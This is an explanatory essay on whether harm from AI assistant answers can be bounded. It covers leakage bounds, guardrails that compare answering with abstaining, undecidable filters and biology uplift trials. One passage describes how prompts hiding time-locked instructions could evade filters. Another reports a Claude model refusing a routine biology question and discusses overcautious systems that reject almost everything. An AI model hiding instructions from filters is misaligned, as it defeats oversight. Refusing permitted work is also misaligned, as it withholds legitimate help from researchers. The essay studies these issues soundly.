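A cake recipe is informative, so by Blackwell's theorem it helps somebody with something. For example, if a thief's accomplice has told her that the code to a vault is the number of grams of flour in a well-known recipe, the recipe is all she still needs to open the vault. If Θ contains every logically possible reader, the recipe has a marginal bound close to 1, and so does any other text from which somebody could build a code.

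A developer can reasonably leave this thief out of Θ, because an accomplice who knows the code could have told her the number directly. Refusing to give out recipes would not protect the vault. But leaving her out requires a judgement about which readers are realistic, and that can't be determined from the text of the recipe alone. The proof about statistical databases relies on a similarly contrived case, since whoever constructs the encrypted tip already knows the private fact.

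Once such readers are excluded, many texts have low bounds. This is the best objection to any sweeping claim that guarantees for text are impossible. A developer doesn't need to bound every harm that might follow from a text, and can count only certain serious ones, such as deaths from a deliberately released pathogen. The recipe brings no realistic reader noticeably closer to releasing a pathogen, so its marginal bound for this harm is about 0. The same would be true of answers to most questions people ask an assistant, such as those about grammar, train times or tax forms.

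Dalrymple and colleagues recommend restrictions of this sort where they fit. They note that developers can sometimes define harm for a particular context. For instance, they suggest that a system for automated medical research might have a limit on how harmful to health the molecules it identifies may be. The post *AI safety is sometimes a model property* defends a related position against Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that safety is not a property of a model. It accepts that many safety measures belong in the whole system or its deployment, but argues that some make sense in the model itself. A model that never writes out complete instructions for a pathogen weapon is safer in one respect whoever uses it, and few honest readers lose anything.

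Restricting which harms count doesn't help with the buffer-overflow explanation, however. The marginal bound is 0.50 if break-ins count. Excluding them may bring the bound close to 0, but then it no longer covers the harm that worried the developer. The harm from a text like this depends on who reads it, so *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) judges safety methods by whether they use information about the real-world context and whether that information is hard for an adversary to manipulate.

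### When the theories differ about the reader

It is implausible that any particular person asking about buffer overflows is a malicious expert, so the relaxed rule of Bengio and colleagues, which takes the plausibility of each theory into account, might avoid the worst case. In one version, a system computes each theory's posterior probability, which combines its prior probability with how well it predicted the data so far. The system then does three things:

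1. It ranks the theories from most to least probable.
2. It keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. It takes the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives, and rejects the action if this exceeds a chosen threshold.

The system thus uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, and α determines what counts as plausible. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the resulting bound never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. The proof does not require the data to be independent samples from an unchanging source.

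Suppose only two theories remain, and they differ only about who is asking. In one, with prior probability 0.999999, the asker is a student, and in the other, with prior probability 0.000001, she is the expert missing one piece. Both theories predict the same question in the same words, so neither the question nor any amount of data about computers changes their odds. Bengio and colleagues describe the same difficulty with another pair of theories, one about whether harm occurs and one about whether anybody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same observations and their relative odds stay the same.

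The bound then depends on α, which determines whether the expert stays in Θ. With δ = 0.01, the guarantee holds with 99% probability. It covers the case in which the asker is the expert only if α is below 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in a hundred million. The system then keeps the theory about the expert, and the bound is 0.60, her probability of doing harm after reading. With α = 0.001, the system discards that theory and the bound falls to 0, the student's figure. The proof then no longer covers the case in which the asker is the expert, though it still covers the student.

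Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound. It is the largest product of any theory's posterior probability and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. If the asker is the expert, the bound is (0.000001 × 0.60) / (0.01 × 0.000001) = 60, which is vacuous because no probability can exceed 1. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the division can make the bound vacuous.

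A theory could instead describe the whole population of askers and treat each one as a random draw. With the million askers above, the probability of serious harm after a random answer is (10 × 0.012 + 0.60 + 0.90) / 1,000,000, or 1.62 in a million. Theories that assume different numbers of experts predict different numbers of break-ins, so the developer could in principle use data to choose between them, but would have to find out about the break-ins and connect them to the people who had asked. The resulting bound would be low and useful, but it would apply only to the average asker.

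Caution reduced the reward even in a simple test where most of the theories did predict different observations. Bengio and colleagues simulated a slot machine with ten arms that exploded, ending the game, if a payout exceeded a certain level. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α close to 1, the system rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. The first open problem they list is how to limit such overcaution, because some simple theories might treat harmless actions as harmful and still fit any amount of data. They suggest giving the system a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. For an assistant, though, showing that students use the explanation harmlessly would not reveal whether the next person to ask is a student.

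### The claim that survives

Suppose a text is useful to the student only if it teaches a certain fact. Suppose also that Θ contains a malicious reader who would get and use the fact if and only if the text taught it, and who would do serious harm with probability p without the fact and q with it. If the text is useful, her marginal harm is q − p, so any bound on marginal harm that holds for every reader in Θ must be at least q − p, which is 0.50 in the example.

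This argument applies when the information a student needs is also what an attacker lacks, and having it would make a large difference to what she can do. In those cases, no bound can be low and valid for all readers while still allowing a useful answer. The argument doesn't apply to information such as cake recipes, and it requires neither Blackwell's theorem nor an ideal reasoner.

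## What has been proved about useful answers, leakage and filters

In the argument about the student and the expert, a developer can only include the fact or leave it out. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proved a more gradual version, in which an assistant may answer some of the time and a reader may become only somewhat more confident. Their theorems limit what an attacker comes to believe, not the harm she does, though the two are related.

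### Leakage

Most tests of a model's safeguards check whether the model wrote something forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues call an attacker who wants such an output a security adversary. She scores 1 if the output belongs to a set of forbidden texts and 0 otherwise. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a forbidden question, such as how to take over a certain kind of server, and doesn't care whether any single output looks forbidden. She may work it out by combining the answers to several permissible questions. The theory represents her by her prior beliefs, the probabilities she assigns to the possible answers before she asks the assistant anything.

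Leakage is how much a text raises her confidence in the correct answer to the forbidden question:

leakage = p(after) × log[p(after) / p(before)]

Suppose the question has four possible answers, and she at first considers them equally likely. If the buffer-overflow explanation raises her confidence in the correct one from 0.25 to 0.70, the leakage, using natural logarithms, is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.25), or about 0.72. For a reader whose confidence rises from 0.95 to 0.97, it is about 0.02.

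The measure multiplies the logarithm by the final confidence because the logarithm alone, though more familiar, gives a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same score as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9, since both are ninefold. After the multiplication, the scores are 0.02 and 1.98. The measure also ignores any confidence the attacker gains in permissible answers, because the developer has no reason to object if she becomes certain of a wrong and harmless answer, however much that changes her mind.

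A misleading text can lower her confidence in the correct answer, which makes the leakage negative. The average over everything the assistant might write cannot be negative if she updates her beliefs correctly and her expectations about the assistant are accurate. (Blackwell's theorem has a similar implication, that an ideal reader never expects to lose by learning more.)

Ranking readers by leakage can give quite a different order from ranking them by harm. The table gives invented beliefs for the four readers of the explanation, with their marginal harm from the earlier example.

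| Reader type | Confidence before | Confidence after | Leakage | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Malicious novice | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.002 |
| Malicious expert missing one piece | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Malicious expert missing nothing | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0 |

The expert missing one piece already suspected the answer, so the explanation leaks half as much to her as to the novice. But it makes her far more dangerous, because she has the skills to use what she learns. Among readers who end up equally confident, leakage is always largest for the one who knew least at the start. To turn a limit on leakage into a limit on harm, a developer would therefore also need a model of what each reader can do with the knowledge.

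### Answering some of the time

To set a leakage bound, a developer chooses a number ε and a set Φ of attackers' prior beliefs. The expected leakage must then be at most ε for every prior in Φ, whatever the attacker asks. Φ has the same role as the set of reader types, Θ, in a harm bound.

Glukhov and colleagues describe one method that meets such a bound, adapted from a 1994 technique for protecting the privacy of people who answer surveys. The assistant prepares its ordinary answer, releases it with probability t, and otherwise returns a safe response, such as an empty one. They set

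t = min(ε / worst-case expected leakage, 1).

The proof assumes that an empty response leaks nothing. The ordinary answer leaks at most the worst-case amount on average, and the attacker gets it only a fraction t of the time, so the expected leakage is at most t times the worst case, which is at most ε. If ε is 0.05 and the worst case is 0.72, then t is 0.05/0.72, so the assistant gives the ordinary answer about 7% of the time.

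An assistant that went silent only on dangerous subjects might reveal something by its silence. This method avoids the problem because the worst case covers all questions as well as all priors, so the same t applies to every question. If the developer used the method for everything, the assistant would also ignore about 93% of harmless questions, such as those about train times.

The loss of usefulness exactly matches the gain in safety if an empty response is useless to an honest user. The expected usefulness of an answer then falls to t times its original value, so the student also gets 7%.

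The choice of Φ affects this figure as much as the choice of ε. If Φ contains only the two experts, the worst case is 0.36 and the assistant answers about 14% of the time. Adding an attacker whose confidence would rise from 0.001 to 0.90 raises the worst case to 0.90 × ln(900), or about 6.1, and the assistant then answers less than 1% of the time. Under this measure, the attackers who would do the least with an answer cause the largest drop in how often the assistant answers.

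The same method can limit harm directly. A full answer raises the expert's probability of doing serious harm by 0.50, so answering with probability t raises it by 0.50 × t. A marginal bound of 0.01 then allows the assistant to give the explanation at most one time in fifty, whether the student or the expert asks. Changing t allows any compromise between usefulness and a low bound, but the student and the expert always have the same chance of getting an answer.

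### Asking again

An attacker who gets an empty response can repeat the question. If the assistant answers 6.9% of the time, she has a 51% chance of getting at least one answer in ten attempts, since 1 − 0.931^10 is about 0.51. Her expected leakage is then 0.51 × 0.72, or about 0.37.

Glukhov and colleagues prove that k answers leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between the answers. For the ten attempts, the dependence term is zero because the prepared answer is the same each time and a fresh random draw determines whether it is released. The bound is therefore kε, or 0.50, which is above 0.37.

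The dependence term can also account for all of the leakage. Suppose one answer contains a random digit, and another contains the last digit of the sum of that digit and a secret digit. Each answer alone leaks nothing about the secret, but anyone with both can recover it by subtracting.

To keep the total for ten independent questions at 0.05, a developer would have to set ε to 0.005 for each, and the assistant would answer only 0.7% of the time. The theorem assumes that the assistant handles each question without any record of what it has already told the same person. It also requires a value for k, which is hard to determine if an attacker can keep opening new accounts. In experiments, Glukhov and colleagues found that a model with filters on its inputs and outputs could still leak substantial forbidden knowledge through its answers.

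### The limit for any method

Answering at random is crude, and a cleverer method might remove only the dangerous part of an answer. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a limit that applies to every method satisfying the leakage bound. They calculate an honest reader's gain like leakage, but add it up over every possible answer to her own question. The limit on this gain is

ε + U + R.

U is the uncertainty she would still have about her own question if she knew the answer to the forbidden one. R measures how much the assistant's response changes the attacker's beliefs about permissible answers to the forbidden question, and is calculated in the same way as leakage. The theorem takes the smallest value of U + R over all forbidden questions and all priors in Φ, so the result depends on the forbidden question most closely related to hers.

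Knowing how to take over a server doesn't help answer a question about train times. If that question has four equally likely answers, U is ln 4, or about 1.39, which is also the most anyone could learn about it. The theorem therefore places no real restriction on the answer, even though the random method would have withheld it most of the time.

Now suppose the student and the attacker ask the same question and start with the same beliefs. Knowing the answer to the forbidden question would settle the student's question, so U is 0. Suppose also that the explanation raises confidence in the correct answer from 0.25 to 0.70 and lowers each of the three wrong answers from 0.25 to 0.10. The student's gain from a full explanation is 0.72 + 3 × 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.25), or about 0.45. If she gets the full explanation 7% of the time, her expected gain is about 0.03. The limit is also about 0.03, because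 R is about −0.02 and 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

In principle, a larger R would let the student gain more. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a method may be more useful if its responses make attackers more confident in permissible conclusions. But a student with the same question would also become more confident in a wrong answer, which the formula counts as a gain even though the student would fail the exam.

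Many real cases lie between these two. A student may want to know why programs should check the length of their input, while the attacker wants to know how to exploit one particular crash. The answer to the attacker's question would settle only part of the student's, so U is above 0 and the assistant may have room for a useful answer. But the theorem sets only an upper limit and doesn't guarantee that any method can reach it.

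The proofs of this limit and of the bound for k answers also assume that the reader's beliefs follow the rules of probability perfectly. Such a reader would learn nothing from an answer that only worked out the consequences of facts she already had, although a real attacker might have needed months to work them out. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) allow for such limits in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. They model a game in which a defender and an attacker are short of information or computing power, and a less constrained AI gives public advice. They prove that there is a fundamental trade-off in helping the defender with advice that remains public.

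### The precedent in privacy

An earlier proof of the same kind shows that a useful database can expose a private fact to someone who has the right outside information. Dwork first published it in *Differential Privacy* (2006), and Dwork and Naor later extended it.

Adding noise to the database's answers doesn't prevent the breach if the answers stay mostly correct. The person preparing the outside tip can build an error-correcting code into it, so that an analyst who gets slightly wrong answers can still recover the private fact. Dwork and Naor also show that the attack can be carried out with little computing power if the person preparing the tip can find the private fact efficiently.

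Assuming that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the database doesn't help either. According to *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023), the result holds even for a single fixed, publicly known prior, because the outside tip is enough to cause the breach.

Differential privacy, the relative guarantee that replaced the absolute one, has a parameter that sets its strength. When the parameter is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1. A damaging disclosure can still happen, but including that person's record hardly changes its probability.

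This guarantee weakens quickly for groups. For 100 people, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, which is no meaningful protection. Dwork accepts this because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. The fact about buffer overflows that an attacker lacks is more like a fact about a large group than like one person's record.

Differential privacy partly inspired the work on leakage, but a leakage bound is closer to Dalenius's older goal, because it limits what an attacker can learn from the assistant at all. A developer can achieve such a bound by allowing some leakage and limiting Φ, but the theorems show how much usefulness the assistant may lose.

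### Recognising forbidden text

Theorems about filters concern a different problem, telling forbidden text from permitted text. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study guards, programs that read a prompt and an output and then block or pass the output. The policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

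They prove that, for a model that can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct verdict on whether a string is forbidden. Such an algorithm can serve as an exact guard. Conversely, if we have an exact guard, we can decide whether a string is forbidden by trying every combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produces that string, then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce every string.

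If a policy is undecidable, every guard for it makes infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could correct finitely many with a list of exceptions and so decide the policy. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether a text violates a policy that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic, or one that forbids exactly the programs that would do something harmful when run.

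Amer and colleagues extend the result to harmful instructions by imagining a recipient who carries out any program described in a message, exactly and with unlimited time and memory. For any computer program, a message can tell this recipient to run the program and, if it finishes, to do something harmful. The message is harmful if and only if the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine whether every program finishes, so no algorithm can recognise every harmful message to this recipient. Human readers have limited time and make mistakes, and Amer and colleagues caution that the result is "not a theorem about persuasion".

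The theorem also doesn't show that guards work badly in practice. A model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many outputs, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would in principle be an exact guard. Even without a maximum, Amer and colleagues show that, for any given pattern of outputs, some guard blocks every forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as one likes, though there may be no general method for building it.

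*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a guard can exist in principle but take too long to run, assuming that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as they seem. The paper's main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. In the standard version, the solver must repeatedly square a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Each step needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. The sender knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut.

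Ball and colleagues construct a model that finds a puzzle of this kind in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt, solves it and follows the instructions inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, and can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. They also prove that a model can output ordinary-looking text that hides harmful content so well that no efficient filter detects it, even one that runs longer than the model.

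These proofs show that such models can exist, but Ball and colleagues concede that the ones they construct may behave in a contrived way. They argue that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked contrived before someone exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object to the assumptions behind the result about outputs. In that proof, a "harmfulness oracle" scores each output, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. They argue that if anyone could compute the score, the computation would itself be a filter. The proof therefore requires an oracle that can do something the filter can't, and a model that sends the oracle secret messages. Such a model would violate what they call completeness, the requirement that a system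 behave as intended when nobody is attacking it. So the result is most relevant to people who must filter a model they didn't build and have reason to distrust.

### A perfect recogniser

The explanation of buffer overflows contains no hidden message, and working out its effect on the four readers doesn't require solving an undecidable problem. Even a perfect recogniser with unlimited computing power, able to calculate the marginal harm of any text for any type of reader, would not show the developer which of the four had asked.

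In the definitions that Amer and colleagues use, each recipient has a policy that forbids the messages that lead that recipient to a harmful action. Suppose the expert missing one piece would break into the server if and only if she got the explanation. Her policy then forbids the explanation, while the student's permits it. Both policies might be decidable, so each reader could have an exact guard. But a single deterministic guard gives the same verdict whenever the prompt and explanation are the same, so if the student and the expert type the same prompt, it is wrong about one of them.

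A single guard could exactly enforce a policy that forbids any message harmful to at least one reader, but it would withhold the explanation from the student. The harmfulness oracle in the proof by Ball and colleagues also gives each text one score, regardless of who reads it. Improving deployed classifiers can reduce mistakes about what a text contains, but it can't make the same text equally harmless to both readers.

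Knowing who the reader is doesn't make content easier to judge. If the expert proved she was a security researcher and asked for a long program, the developer would still have to work out what the program did.

Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a ban on a list of harmful actions exactly if it observes everything a software agent does and can stop any action before it happens. This avoids the difficulty of predicting a program's behaviour from its text. An assistant's developer can't monitor a human reader this way, because the reader may act on an explanation weeks later and on somebody else's computer.

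## Measuring harm against what the reader could already do

Marginal harm is a difference, so it depends on both the text and what the reader would have done without it. The expert missing one piece had a 0.10 chance of doing serious harm without the buffer-overflow explanation and a 0.60 chance with it, assuming she would never find the missing fact elsewhere. But someone who gets no answer from an assistant may well try another source, such as the web, a library, another model or a human teacher. Each alternative is a possible baseline b, and the marginal harm relative to it is H(y, θ) − H(b, θ).

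### Five baselines for one explanation

Suppose a developer gives an answer only if it adds less than 0.10 to the expert's probability of doing serious harm. The table uses invented figures to apply this rule to the same explanation at five baselines.

| Baseline | H(b, θ) | Marginal harm of the explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer, and no other source | 0.10 | 0.50 | withhold |
| Library | 0.30 | 0.30 | withhold |
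| Web search | 0.45 | 0.15 | withhold |
| Weaker, openly available model | 0.55 | 0.05 | give |
| Human tutor | 0.65 | −0.05 | give |

The first baseline is the simplest, because a developer can use it without studying what else is available. But it treats the assistant as the only source of the fact, so it exaggerates the effect of refusing to explain something that introductory courses teach. A library has the fact too, but the expert must know what to look up, and she has only noticed that a server crashes. A web search is easier because she can type in the symptoms. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that evaluators should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, and used the internet as the baseline in its own trials.

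An openly available model can explain the symptoms directly, and its developer can't take it back from people who have downloaded it. A human tutor may do better than any written explanation, by answering follow-up questions and spotting mistakes. But a tutor can ask why the reader wants to know, and might call the police. A tutor may therefore be a fair baseline for the student but a poor one for the expert, who can't safely ask a tutor for help.

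A single rating scale can include several baselines. For the April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists rate how much the model would help someone plan a catastrophic chemical or biological attack. A score of 0 meant nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 3 meant about as much help as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant insights that few experts in the world could provide. The median score was 2, between the web search and the specialist, for information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields.

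A developer predicting the effect of refusing should use whatever this particular reader would do next as the baseline. If the developer doesn't know what that is but needs to guarantee a limit on harm, it has to assume the alternative that would help the reader least. In the table, that alternative is getting no answer, which raises the bound back to 0.50.

### The argument from availability

People who say that information "is available anyway" are claiming that H(b, θ) is already about as high as H(y, θ), and sometimes they are right. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused, on biosecurity grounds, to answer a routine research question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. An open-weight model from DeepSeek, which anyone can download, answered it in three and a half minutes for five cents. The molecular biologist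 who wrote the question gave that answer 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. This was one question with one judge, but refusing can't do much to keep information from people who can easily get it elsewhere.

In other cases, as with Bostrom's attention hazards, the information is public but the expert wouldn't have found it without help. The baseline should therefore be her chance of finding and recognising the fact, which may be low even if the fact has been online for years.

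The argument can also justify a series of releases that each add little. Suppose developers may release anything that raises the probability of serious harm by at most 0.05 over what is already available. The first release raises the expert's probability from 0.10 to 0.15, and 0.15 becomes the baseline for the second. After ten releases, none of which broke the rule, her probability is 0.60, the same as the buffer-overflow explanation would have made it. Two companies could reach the same point by taking turns, each citing the other's latest model as the baseline.

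Fixing the baseline at a certain date would prevent this, since the tenth release would then count as adding 0.50. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year, and developers would eventually be withholding information that everybody has. Another option is to let the baseline move but cap the total added by all releases. Developers would then have to share one cap, and somebody would have to track the total.

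A tool can also become available without its developer releasing it. Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, in some cases to limit misuse. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. If they can, a paper that gave an attacker little help when it was published may later become nearly as useful as the tool itself.

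### A guardrail that compares answering with silence

In their July 2026 paper on an honest predictor, Bengio and colleagues use abstaining as the baseline. Before the system releases an answer, its predictor estimates the probability of a specified harmful event if the system releases the answer and if it abstains. The guardrail converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the log-odds for releasing it exceed those for abstaining by at least a threshold α.

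For the expert missing one piece, the log-odds are ln(0.10/0.90), or −2.20, if the system abstains, and ln(0.60/0.40), or 0.41, if it answers. The rise is 2.60, so with α set at 0.5 the guardrail withholds the explanation. The next table gives the rise for other askers, using the figures from the earlier examples. The random asker comes from the population of a million that included ten malicious novices and one malicious expert of each kind.

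| What the predictor knows about the asker | Harm if it abstains | Harm if it answers | Rise in log-odds | Result with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious novice | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.18 | release |
| Expert missing one piece | 0.10 | 0.60 | 2.60 | withhold |
| Expert missing nothing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | release |
| Random asker from the million | 1.10 in a million | 1.62 in a million | 0.39 | release |

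The expert already has everything she needs, so the explanation doesn't affect her, but her presence in the population changes the result for the random asker. If she left, the probabilities would fall to 0.20 in a million without the explanation and 0.72 in a million with it. The rise would be ln(0.72/0.20), or 1.28, and the guardrail would withhold the explanation from everybody.

This happens because, for small probabilities, a rise in log-odds depends on the ratio of the new probability to the old one, not on their difference. If the only askers are students and a single expert missing one piece, the ratio is 0.60/0.10 = 6 and the rise is about 1.79, whether she is one asker in a million or one in a billion. Her rarity cancels out of the ratio, although averaging over readers normally makes rare experts unimportant.

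A small constant, ε, can reverse this result. Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below ε with ε to avoid infinite log-odds. If ε is one in 100,000, both probabilities for the random asker become ε, so the rise is 0 and the guardrail releases the explanation. The choice of ε therefore determines whether the guardrail accounts for rare experts.

The predictor bases its estimates on the context of the query and, optionally, earlier queries. It can calculate a rise of 2.60 only if that context indicates that the asker is the expert. Otherwise it has to average over everyone who might send the same words. It also needs to predict what each of them would do after a refusal. If its estimate takes into account that an open model would answer the same question, it should predict that abstaining makes little difference, so the argument from availability applies to the guardrail too.

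Small rises can add up here too. Five answers that each raise the expert's log-odds by 0.49 would all pass, but together they would raise her probability from 0.10 to about 0.56. Giving the predictor the full history doesn't prevent this, because the earlier answers then appear in both of the cases it compares. Since many acceptable releases could combine into a larger effect, Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit on the whole series, compared with constant silence, and suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases. A deployment's designers must check or assume that it stays within that limit.

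The comparison also assumes that withholding is the safe default. This is reasonable when the question comes from an exam, but not when an administrator asks how to stop an attack in progress. Bengio and colleagues say the threshold needs separate analysis wherever abstaining is itself risky.

The safety theorem concerns predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and it excludes deliberate misuse by humans. An attacker can misuse a correct explanation of buffer overflows without any such error. The guardrail might still stop her, but the theorem doesn't establish how often it would.

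### Trials with novices

Researchers can estimate an assistant's effect by experiment if they accept success at a task as a stand-in for harm. The largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, with safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

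Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine successes, the trial could have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates was 0.24 to 2.62, and Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%.

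Other results favoured the models slightly. In the first core task, growing cells, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

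Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that the novices mainly lacked hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a different explanation for part of the result. They reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so manual skill looked like the obstacle. But many had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. Only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%. That rate may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose correctly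 may also have been better at laboratory work.

A lack of laboratory skill may be less of a barrier to biological misuse than it seems. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest path to such misuse requires only foundational skills.

On computer-based tasks, language models helped novices much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with language models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores, though the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with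 a novice. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed order, so the trial was only partly randomised.

Greater success at a task does not increase harm by the same amount, because an attacker also needs materials, a plan and a motive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a hypothetical repeat of the laboratory trial in which models made success five times as likely. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

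### Experts and newer models

The average gain among novices can't bound the gain of an expert who lacks one piece of information. Suppose one of the 77 people with language models had been such an expert and gained 50 percentage points, while the other 76 gained nothing. The average gain would be 50/77, or about 0.65 percentage points, far too small for a trial of this size to detect. Hong and colleagues also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so no such expert could have taken part. They caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case.

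The largest individual gain in a trial is also hard to identify afterwards. Each participant works either with the models or without them, so nobody can observe how the same person would have done in the other group.

Trials with experts come closer to measuring what a model adds to what the reader could already do. For the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs, but no weapons expertise, 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, significantly better than the six who had only the internet. Ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6, so Mythos Preview removed 2.3 critical failures when the earlier model is the baseline. However, the groups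 were small, and people using the still older Opus 4.5 in a previous trial did better than the Opus 4.6 group, averaging 5.6, although they could spread their 16 hours over an extra day.

Nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. But the average number of failures can hide the person who matters most. A biologist who goes from one failure to none with the model's help can now succeed, yet she lowers the average much less than one who goes from nine to four and still has a protocol that doesn't work. Anthropic's specialists also reported that the model helped most where the user knew least, which might apply to an expert who lacks one piece of knowledge from a neighbouring field. One of them warned that people may not notice mistakes outside their own field.

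Results like these go out of date quickly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and handled badly written questions much less well than 2026 models do. They expect that trials with newer models could find larger gains. The baseline also goes out of date. Hong and colleagues had to block search engines' AI summaries to keep language models out of the comparison group, but an attacker refused by one assistant can still use other AI tools.

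The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observes in a post on the trial's lessons that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles. A developer deciding whether to release a model may therefore have to rely on a trial of an older model, measured against an older baseline.

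## Rules that treat every asker alike

Even an up-to-date trial would not show which of the four readers had just asked about buffer overflows. An assistant that sees only the request must follow a content-only rule, which bases the decision on the request and the possible answer, without independent evidence about the asker. A stated purpose is not independent evidence, because anyone can type one. Developers have tried giving everyone less detail, refusing requests that are probably harmless, and choosing the answer that does best on average over all the people likely to ask. Under each of these rules, some honest readers do not get an answer.

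### Less detail for everyone

OpenAI used to train its models to comply with or refuse a request depending on the intent it suggested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows how much the response then depended on wording. The model o3 gave detailed calculations for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same question was worded more bluntly. GPT-5, trained with a newer method called safe-completion, withheld the figures even when asked the engineering version. It referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a model of the circuit without numbers.

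The training has two stages. In the first, a model that can consult OpenAI's written safety policy produces example responses. It answers harmless questions fully, gives general guidance where the policy restricts the details, and otherwise declines, with a reason and an alternative. OpenAI discards the unsafe examples and trains the new model to reproduce the rest without seeing the policy. In the second stage, automatic graders score each response for safety, s, and helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1, and the model learns to maximise

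reward = h × s.

Suppose a working attack program scores h = 1 and s = 0, an overview of how such attacks work scores h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview.

The policy's test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, without specifying whose barrier. For example, it permits a broad overview of car thieves' common methods, but not targeted or highly actionable help. A user who says they want to blow up a building is refused even otherwise allowed information, which they would receive if they didn't mention that aim.

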